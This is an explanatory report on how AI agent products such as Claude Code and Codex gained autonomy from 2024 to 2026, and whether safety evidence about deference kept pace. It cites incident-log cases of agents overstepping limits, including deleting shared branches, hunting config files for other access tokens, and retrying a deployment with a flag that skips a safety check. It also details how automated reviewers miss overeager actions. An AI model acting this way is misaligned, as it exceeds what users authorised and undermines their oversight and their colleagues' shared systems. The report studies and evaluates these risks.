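# How AI agent products gained autonomy from 2024 to 2026, and whether the safety evidence kept pace

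## What do autonomy and evidence of deference mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files, using a browser or starting other agents. A chatbot can answer a question about a folder of files, while an agent can open the folder, rename the files and delete some of them. Researchers have not settled on a definition, but most use one close to this, as does Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents. Between 2024 and 2026, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became ordinary products, mainly for writing software. Over the same period, agent products came to ask users for permission less often, reach more systems and run for longer with nobody watching.

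An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person deciding. Deference is its tendency to stay within what its user authorised, ask when unsure, and accept being stopped or corrected. When a person no longer makes a decision, the outcome depends more on the agent's deference or on whatever safeguard replaces the person. A developer that raises autonomy can test the agent again under the new conditions or rely on findings from when people supervised it more closely.

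### One task and the places where a decision can sit

Programmers keep parallel copies of a project, called branches, so that they can try things without disturbing the main copy. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern it had built. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

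The agent could have asked which branches the user meant. The product doesn't require it to ask, so whether it does depends on the model's deference.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes, the agent reads files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user would have seen the delete command before it ran, but may not have read it closely. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts and says "approval fatigue" leads people to stop paying attention to what they approve.

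A sandbox sets technical limits on the files, network and systems that an agent's commands can touch. If it lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks network access, the agent could delete local branches without anyone's approval, but a command to delete branches on the server would fail. It would fail even if the user wanted those branches deleted, because the limits don't depend on the user's intent.

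The last option is an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version, auto mode, applies any explicit rules the user has set, then lets through reads and edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. The branch deletion would go there. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results of commands, which might contain hostile text. Anthropic also instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to tidy up branches therefore does not authorise a mass deletion on the server.

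OpenAI's reviewer acts only at the edge of the sandbox. The agent works inside the limits without review, and its requests to cross them go to the reviewer instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent can still reach only the same files and network. OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's, including the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands. In both products, the agent learns of a denial and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and Codex interrupts the agent's turn. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

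### How autonomy rises

An AI agent can gain autonomy while its model stays the same. Its reach can widen, as when a new connection to a production database lets it do damage it could not do before, even if a person still approves every step. It can also ask for approval less often, as when a user switches from Manual mode to auto mode. A single change can raise autonomy in one way and lower it in the other, as when a tight sandbox lets everything inside it run without approval but narrows the agent's reach.

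Longer runs also raise autonomy, because a person who can check each step of a ten-minute session will not do so for eight hours. Running more agents at once has a similar effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic blog post, describes approving each command as the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel, so both changes create pressure to drop approval prompts. Using several agents also makes it less clear what the user authorised. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic added a review at the point of delegation for this reason.

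The remaining way a product can gain autonomy is through a change in its default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced automated review as the starting mode on several plans. A new default changes who uses an existing option, even if it adds none. People who sought out auto mode earlier presumably knew what they were choosing, so records of their use may not describe people who get it by leaving the settings alone.

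The best-known scale of agent autonomy, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), ranks agents by the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement.

| Level | User's role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent acts only on request or after approval. |
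| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. |
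| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch. |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues take one request, for an account of generative AI's economic impact, through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The scale therefore excludes an agent's reach, which they call "agency". In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The separation makes sense for product design, but in the branch case it leaves out the most important fact, that the agent could delete things on a shared server.

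The length of a run and the number of agents do not determine the autonomy level either. An automated reviewer has no clear place on the scale, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and a reviewer makes none. Someone who turns on auto mode is mostly no longer an approver, but can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which an observer cannot do. The scale also does not measure attention. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4, and an approver who accepts everything without reading it is in practice close to an observer.

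### What counts as evidence of deference

The most common failure of deference in coding agents is the overeager action, a harmful or unauthorised step that an agent takes while trying to complete the user's task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager when the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. This definition is difficult to apply because users rarely spell out what they authorise.

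In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) judge actions against the user's "mandate", roughly what a reasonable user would expect. They cut real coding sessions off partway, had one model play the user and write the computer's responses, and watched what the model under test did next. The scenarios included a colleague's password within reach, a read-only file in the way of the task, and a user who only asked questions. Each of three models did worst in a different scenario, and a written rule against touching read-only files stopped two of the models but not the third. The exact ranking deserves some caution because the computer's responses were invented and the grading model came from the same family as one of the tested models. Still, a model that respects one kind of limit may ignore another, and a single score for deference would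 hide that.

These tests focus on whether agents overstep. Deference also includes asking for input, and usage records provide limited evidence of that. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Evidence that a model defers is easy to confuse with evidence that a safeguard catches it when it doesn't. Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. The model had already overstepped in all 52 cases, so this rate does not measure how often it oversteps. A better reviewer would lower the rate without making the model more deferential.

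A low number of reported harms is even weaker evidence, because it can have several causes. In the branch case, no harm would be reported whether the agent asked first, a reviewer blocked the command, or the deletion removed only branches that nobody needed. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million agent actions on its public API that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about the agents people were running in late 2025 and early 2026, but it doesn't show how the same model would behave without a human in the loop. The estimates also came from Claude, which classified single actions out of context.

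### A claim with its scope

Evidence of deference supports claims only about the model, permissions, run length and supervision used in the test. Qu and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, in an agent product called OpenHands. The agent ran inside a container and had command-line and file tools, with the approval gate off and no person supervising. Given one harmless task per run, it took an out-of-scope action in 1.1% of the runs it completed.

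With the approval gate off, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, compared with 1.1% in OpenHands on the same 500 scenarios. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to the products' own policies, since OpenHands tends to stop and ask whether to continue. The 1.1% therefore partly reflects OpenHands as well as the model. Their automatic scoring was somewhat harsh (in a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with about three-quarters of the runs it had marked as overeager), but that seems unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference.

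The wording of the task also matters, though it is less clear how much. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed only the passage stating what the user consented to. The rate for another model, GLM-4.6, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. When they also varied four other features of the scenarios, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

In a long session, software may compress the conversation to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove a limit the user stated early on, such as "don't push", from what the automated reviewer reads. The run could then continue without that limit, which a test of single tasks would not detect. Qu and colleagues tested without anyone approving actions, but that is less of a worry for this claim, because adding a careful approver should only make the agent safer.

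So when a developer raises an agent's autonomy, the test is whether someone gathered the evidence on the same model, permissions, run length and supervision, and published it before the change took effect. The timing matters because evidence that arrives later comes after users have already borne the risk. There are four possible verdicts:

- Refreshed: new evidence matches the new scope on all four points, and the public could read it before the change.
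- Partly refreshed: new evidence exists but leaves a gap. It may match only some of the four points, cover the safeguard without the model's own deference, or appear after the change.
- Carried forward: the developer relies on evidence from the earlier, narrower scope. This can be reasonable if there is a good argument that the difference does not matter.
- No public evidence found: the public record holds neither new results nor older ones that the developer relied on. Companies run tests that they never publish, so this verdict describes what outsiders can check and does not prove that no test took place.

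## How much autonomy did products offer, and how much did users take?

Makers set an agent product's limits and defaults, and users adjust the settings within them. Makers announce their changes with a date, but the public can see how users change settings only if the maker publishes counts. The most detailed counts come from Anthropic and cover one product, Claude Code, whose largest group of users is programmers.

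### What the makers changed

Agents that operate a computer reached the public before approval prompts became a pressing problem. Anthropic released its computer use feature in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, in January 2025. Steps to remove prompts came later, mostly in coding agents. Manual mode was still Claude Code's default in March 2026. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it didn't let a user "kick off a large task and walk away".

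Anthropic had already added a sandbox, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), and found that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. InfoQ (2025) reported that safe commands within the sandbox's limits need no approval, and the user is notified at once if the agent tries to go outside them. Codex has a similar design. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent starts with network access off and a sandbox that usually covers only the current project, and a separate policy controls when it must stop and ask.

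Both companies then put an automated reviewer where the person had been, and Anthropic went on to change the default.

| Date | Step | What changed | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sandbox in Claude Code | Commands inside set limits run without a prompt. | Fewer prompts, narrower reach |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode in Claude Code, as a preview | A second model decides on actions in place of the user. Customers on the Team plan can turn it on. | Fewer prompts, longer runs |
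| 23 April 2026 | Auto-review in Codex | A second model decides on requests to leave the sandbox. | Fewer prompts, same sandbox |
| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode for all Claude Code users | Anyone can select it. | More people with the option |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode as Claude Code's default | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in it. | Fewer prompts for people who change nothing |
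| Late October 2026 | Automated review as the default in most Claude apps | New sessions on the same plans start with it. | The same change outside Claude Code |
| By December 2026 | Auto mode as the default on all plans | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it from version 2.1.283. | The same change for business customers |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that administrators had to approve the March preview of auto mode, and developers then had to switch it on. Anthropic also recommended using it in isolated environments, which hold little that an agent could damage. By September, Anthropic's documentation listed the isolation that auto mode needs as "None", adding that a sandbox or container gives extra protection. Developers could now run auto mode on their ordinary machines without going against Anthropic's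 advice, a change that the table's dates do not show.

Anthropic announced the new default on 7 August and applied it a week later. People who had already chosen a starting mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. It planned to extend the default to Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers within about a month, to give administrators time to review the change. On 23 September the documentation still listed Manual mode as the starting mode for those customers, so the rollout seems to have been slower than planned. By December, the documentation gave the same default for every plan, although settings could still change it.

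The October step extended automated review to most of Anthropic's Claude apps. Anthropic announced it in a note at the top of the August post, where it also said that the post's data is specific to Claude Code. That limitation matters because agents are unusually easy to supervise in coding, where people can run the code to see if it works and compare versions before releasing anything. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic warned that people might move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, but a default takes effect immediately.

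Smaller changes also steered people towards fewer approval prompts. By September 2026, when Claude Code asked the user to approve a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the prompt could include an option to approve it and switch the session to auto mode. When users were asked to approve a plan, the first option was to start work in auto mode. A command that checks the user's setup proposed making auto mode the default on some platforms. Users still made the decision in each case, but they could choose less supervision with one keystroke.

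Auto mode changes how much the agent defers to the user as well as who approves its actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the user's instructions rely on it asking. Records of how often Claude Code asked questions in Manual mode therefore may not apply to auto mode.

Auto mode reduced the agent's autonomy for users who had turned off every check. It added a reviewer, and it sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic aimed the feature at these users. For people who had carefully approved each command, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression". Making it the default gave the agent the same level of autonomy for both groups, which was less than the first group had allowed and more than the second had.

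OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review as a way for Codex to work longer with fewer approvals, and gave productivity as the reason: "A personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". OpenAI was stricter about what Codex could access. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, which turns on Auto-review, requires the sandbox, and allows network access only to expected destinations, with approval needed for unfamiliar ones. The user must still approve each application that Codex operates on their computer. OpenAI reported that sessions under Auto-review stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. If a session had stopped every three minutes, a 200-fold drop would mean one stop in ten hours, so most sessions would never stop.

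### How long agents ran

The makers' claims about long runs are mostly anecdotes. The most specific comes from Vorwerck, who quotes a customer who said an agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This shows that a seven-hour run can produce something, but not how often such runs fail or what else the agent did along the way. The customer could review the pull requests, but actions such as reading a password file would not appear in them.

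Other claims are vaguer. Anthropic wrote in August that auto mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running for hours, and mentioned that Nuro, a customer, uses it for overnight research agents. Neither statement is based on a published test of multi-hour runs. OpenAI said that Auto-review increased its confidence in long tasks without live human oversight, based on internal use and tests of whether the reviewer stops dangerous actions. Those tests measure the safeguard, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves several hours into a task.

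Usage data give a more modest picture. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, and almost everything below the 99th percentile also stayed roughly flat. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, so by January about one turn in a thousand ran longer than that.

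The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later figures describe a different population. The earlier rise could also reflect a change in who was using the product, a change in users' habits, or both.

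Turn length also misses some autonomy, because faster models and agents that hand work to subagents can finish the same work in less time without giving the user any more control. Counting actions avoids this problem. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Claude classified the sessions and judged that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

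How much users defer to an agent often depends on who decides how the work is done. A user who asks for a bug fix has decided what to do, and the agent then decides which files to edit, which commands to run and whether to use a password it comes across. Agents also took more actions when users gave them more freedom, taking about 8 per turn when the user made most of the "how" decisions and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. Each prompt led to 12 actions for experts and 5 for novices.

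The work also moved closer to live systems. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and running pipelines, grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake in a deployment may be harder to undo than one in a local file. The categories don't show which systems the agent could reach, but they suggest that its reach grew along with the length of each chain.

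Both of Anthropic's studies cover interactive sessions, in which a person can type while the agent works. They leave out runs started by a script, which are the most likely to have nobody watching. Anthropic says this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority for future work. The published averages therefore describe the more supervised part of Claude Code's use and may not cover the claimed overnight runs well.

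### What users did with approval

More people now use agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

Individual users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for a person, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. None of these sessions had the safeguard designed for this autonomy, the reviewer in auto mode, because Anthropic didn't release auto mode until March.

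Anthropic reads the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust, but notes that Manual mode was the default and some people may just have been adjusting the product to their taste. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and people who disliked the tool early presumably never reached 750 sessions. If trust did explain the rise, each user had at least some experience to base it on. When auto mode is the default, the newest users, who had previously auto-approved the least, start at about the level of autonomy that experienced users once chose after months.

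Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic argues that people still supervise as they gain experience, but move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% of respondents reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed.

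But interruptions measure supervision only loosely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some actions also finish too quickly to interrupt. A watching user can stop a ten-minute rewrite halfway through, but a command that deletes a shared branch may finish before they have read it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would raise the interruption rate even if they weren't watching more closely.

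On Anthropic's public API, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, so people oversee agents least on the tasks where agents make the most choices.

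Users who still get permission prompts approve nearly all of them. The reported approval rate was 93% when auto mode was introduced and 97% in Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The two figures may cover different periods or count prompts differently, so the increase is weak evidence that users became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most commands that an agent proposes are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives. As evidence of fatigue, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This is suggestive, but some of the gap arises because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, through an option labelled "No, keep planning". Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment in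 which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

Many Claude Code users also avoid approval prompts by writing allow rules, which approve matching commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Some rules are far broader than they look. A rule that approves anything starting with "python" approves almost everything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

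Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for programming languages that amount to the same thing, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who have a rule. If they are shares of all users, about half of users have a rule this broad, including nearly everyone who has written one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about a quarter of users do. Either way, many users in Manual mode had given up most of its protection.

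Bypass mode skips almost all checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in it. The documentation recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which limit the damage an agent can do. The 25% figure doesn't separate sessions that followed this advice from much riskier sessions on a work laptop with real credentials.

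Clicking "don't ask again" turns one approval into a standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warned that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and should not count as stable preferences. Participants based their decisions on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, their familiarity with the agent, and where the agent was running. An allow rule records the approval but not these circumstances. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

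The fullest account of developers approving agents' actions without close review comes from Wu and colleagues, who asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action in August and September 2026. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

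Wu and colleagues also tested whether people who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards. They compared reported autonomy in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, with people's approval habits and their use of safeguards like restricting the agent's access or logging its actions. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but with more use of safeguards in none of 110.

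Among people who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The link held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven action types.

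The survey relies on self-reported behaviour, and its sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid research platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other poor responses. The pattern for safety-critical work is based on only 65 people, and could partly reflect a tendency to give the same answer, such as "often", to different questions. Anthropic's records of actual behaviour point in the same direction, though, and the two sources have different weaknesses.

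In the survey, 51% of developers had intervened because the agent changed more than they had asked for, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These figures count people who gave each reason for intervening, so they can't be turned into a rate per task. They show that ordinary users are familiar with agents overstepping, though many still approve actions without close review.

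### Autonomy that rises without a release

A developer usually publishes its safety tests in a system card, a report released with a new model, but users can give an agent more autonomy between releases. For example, a programmer might install Claude Code in Manual mode and, over several months, click "don't ask again" on common commands, add a rule that approves anything starting with "python", and begin leaving sessions to run over lunch. The agent would then have broader permissions, longer runs and less supervision, even if the model stayed the same and the developer released nothing.

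By the four-part standard for a claim about deference, a test of the model in Manual mode no longer matches how this programmer uses it. But there was no particular date on which anyone would have published a new test. The programmer can't run one, because they would have to repeat many tasks and check every action against what they had authorised. The maker could, but only if it noticed the gradual change in use and treated it as a reason to test.

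The same thing happens across the user base. Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and took this as a sign that model capability was not the only cause. It suggested that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. It concluded that an agent's autonomy in practice comes from the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully describe it.

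A single figure for deference also covers very different situations. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked in each of the 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. The rest was specific to a developer and a task, or was noise. Two people using the same agent for the same work may therefore give it quite different amounts of freedom, and a test run only in the default mode, or only with every check off, would represent just one of them.

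People who loosen the settings can fairly be said to have accepted the risk, particularly in bypass mode, which Anthropic labels clearly. That argument is weaker when a rule looks narrow but approves almost everything, and weaker still for colleagues whose shared systems the agent can reach, since they didn't choose the settings. Even when users have accepted the risk, it remains unclear whether the agent will stay within what they want once nobody is approving its steps.

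With the August 2026 default, Anthropic decided to give many people's agents more autonomy at once. It announced the date in advance and published evidence about its reviewer alongside the change. New evidence is easiest to ask for at a moment like this. Most of the shift in Anthropic's own statistics, from auto-approval in late 2025 to the allow rules of June 2026, happened earlier, without such a moment.

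### Does success on long tasks show deference?

Anthropic's February study argues from these trends that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, raising autonomy would mostly bring use in line with what models can already do, and new evidence at each step would matter less.

Three findings support the argument that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Turns lengthened gradually rather than jumping when new models were released, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that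 would take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

This is fairly convincing as an argument about capability. Anthropic acknowledges that the METR comparison is loose, because METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person rather than how long the model runs. A model could finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. But an agent that succeeds more often with less help can probably do more than before, and users may well have been slow to notice.

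The evidence that agents can "handle" tasks concerns whether they complete them, not whether they stay within the limits their users set. Claude judged whether sessions succeeded. Anthropic's later study, which explains the method in more detail, lists passing tests, saved changes and an approving user among the signs of success. An agent that did the job but also read a colleague's password file could show all of these signs.

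Some oversteps may even raise the success rate. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. If these attempts had worked, the tasks might have counted as successes. If the agents had stopped to ask the user instead, their sessions might have counted as human interventions.

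Persisting when it meets obstacles probably helps an agent complete long tasks, but also makes it more likely to overstep. Qu and colleagues' results fit this, since the same model overstepped far less in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, than in Claude Code. Their tasks were too short to show how this trade-off develops over hours, but longer and harder tasks presumably contain more obstacles, and so more chances for an agent to go around one.

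The fall in interventions is similarly ambiguous, because people intervene less both when the agent needs less correction and when they watch it less closely. Both explanations probably apply, since auto-approval rises with experience and Anthropic's staff were gaining experience over the same months. The figures don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff may also write better instructions than most users, which would leave fewer details for the agent to fill in.

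METR's result cannot show whether agents defer to users. As Anthropic describes them, METR's tests have no human interaction and no real-world consequences, so the agent has nobody to ask and nothing to damage. An agent that ignored its user's limits could score as well as a careful one. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, objected to the study, arguing that the length of a session does not show whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised. The commenter proposed measuring the fraction of an agent's actions that fell within authority the user had explicitly granted.

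The rate at which agents overstep users' limits is hard to measure because users rarely state those limits in full, but it is the right thing to measure. To support the overhang argument for deference, Anthropic would need to show that this rate stays level or falls as runs get longer and approval disappears, which even very high success rates can't show.

Anthropic's study contains some evidence about deference. On difficult tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 12% were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval before acting. The agent in the incident log failed to make this kind of request when it lacked a password. However, these figures leave out cases where Claude Code should have asked but didn't.

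They also predate auto mode. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before acting, but Anthropic later made auto mode the default, and it nudges the agent to ask less often. The February study's most direct finding on deference is therefore the one auto mode is most likely to have changed.

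## What evidence of deference came with the releases before automated review?

Most of a typical system card covers risks other than failures of deference. OpenAI's cards for its agents mainly report whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. OpenAI also reports how well the model resists prompt injection, which is hostile text on a web page or in a file meant to redirect the agent. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still delete its user's files while tidying up.

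Before Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, it and OpenAI had both published some tests that relate more directly to deference. OpenAI measured how often its browser agents ask before taking a consequential action, and whether its coding agents destroy their users' work. Anthropic measured overeager actions.

### Asking before a consequential action

Operator, which OpenAI released to a limited group of users as a preview in January 2025, runs errands such as ordering groceries through a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first tested a version of the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person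 and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing an action that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked 92% of the time on average when OpenAI's policy called for confirmation.

OpenAI designed Operator so that a user would be present to respond. On sensitive sites such as email services, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, and it refused 94% of them in a test.

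OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. The estimate is close to the 92% score, so OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the agent asked. That assumes users read every request and notice the error. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, which suggests they may not. But people may read more carefully when an agent asks only before purchases and emails.

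The score also doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its users would soon stop reading the questions. OpenAI did measure how often Operator refused harmless requests, and found that it did so much more often than GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI published no similar figure for unnecessary confirmation requests.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave Operator a new model based on o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) reran the same confirmation test and reported 94%, up from 92% for the previous version. The new model asked before every financial transaction in the test, and Watch Mode stayed in place. Both scores were available on the day of the change.

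In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new agent scored 91.0% on confirmations, and the two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI had previously published higher scores for Operator, 92% and 94%. It did not explain the difference, so the test or its scoring may have changed, which makes the new agent harder to compare with earlier results.

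OpenAI warned that 91.0% was an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the scoring. The three agents scored within about a percentage point of one another, or roughly eight tasks if the test still had 607, which is too close to show that any of them asked more reliably than the others.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also scored the most serious actions separately. The agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and changes to access permissions (such as those on shared documents), and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. These scores are more useful than the average because a missed confirmation matters more before a bank payment than before a restaurant booking. If these figures are right, nearly all of the agent's missed confirmations were on less serious actions.

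The agent did worse on a related test, refusing 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. The confirmation test would not reveal this drop because it measures whether the agent asks before acting.

At launch, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent's terminal to a narrow type of network request, mainly for downloading images and public datasets. It also turned off the agent's memory and kept Watch Mode on sensitive sites. The company wrote of each limit that it "may revisit this in the future". If OpenAI relaxed Watch Mode, the confirmation scores would be less useful, because they measure how often the agent asks, not what it does when nobody answers.

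*ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the card, objected that OpenAI did not address misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The objection is fair as a description of the card, where OpenAI treats a failure to ask for confirmation as a mistake. But the confirmation test would record that failure whatever its cause, at least on tasks like those it includes.

By March 2026 OpenAI had replaced the test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from a "new improved version" but does not state what OpenAI improved or how many tasks it used. OpenAI reran GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex on the new version but published no scores on it for Operator or ChatGPT agent.

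| Date | Agent or model | Version of the test | Share of required confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Original, 607 tasks | 92% |
| May 2025 | Operator with o3 | Original, rerun | 94% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Similar test; Operator's scores restated as 90.8% and 92.1% | 91.0% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | New version | 94% in general; 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes communications |

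The 94% in the last row and the similar figure from May 2025 come from different tests, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from them whether its agents asked more or less often in 2026 than Operator did.

OpenAI had trained earlier models to follow a single policy on when to ask, but it trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a policy written into its instructions. OpenAI can update that policy quickly, and software developers who build on the model can supply their own, although OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions still apply. Users could not yet customise the policy.

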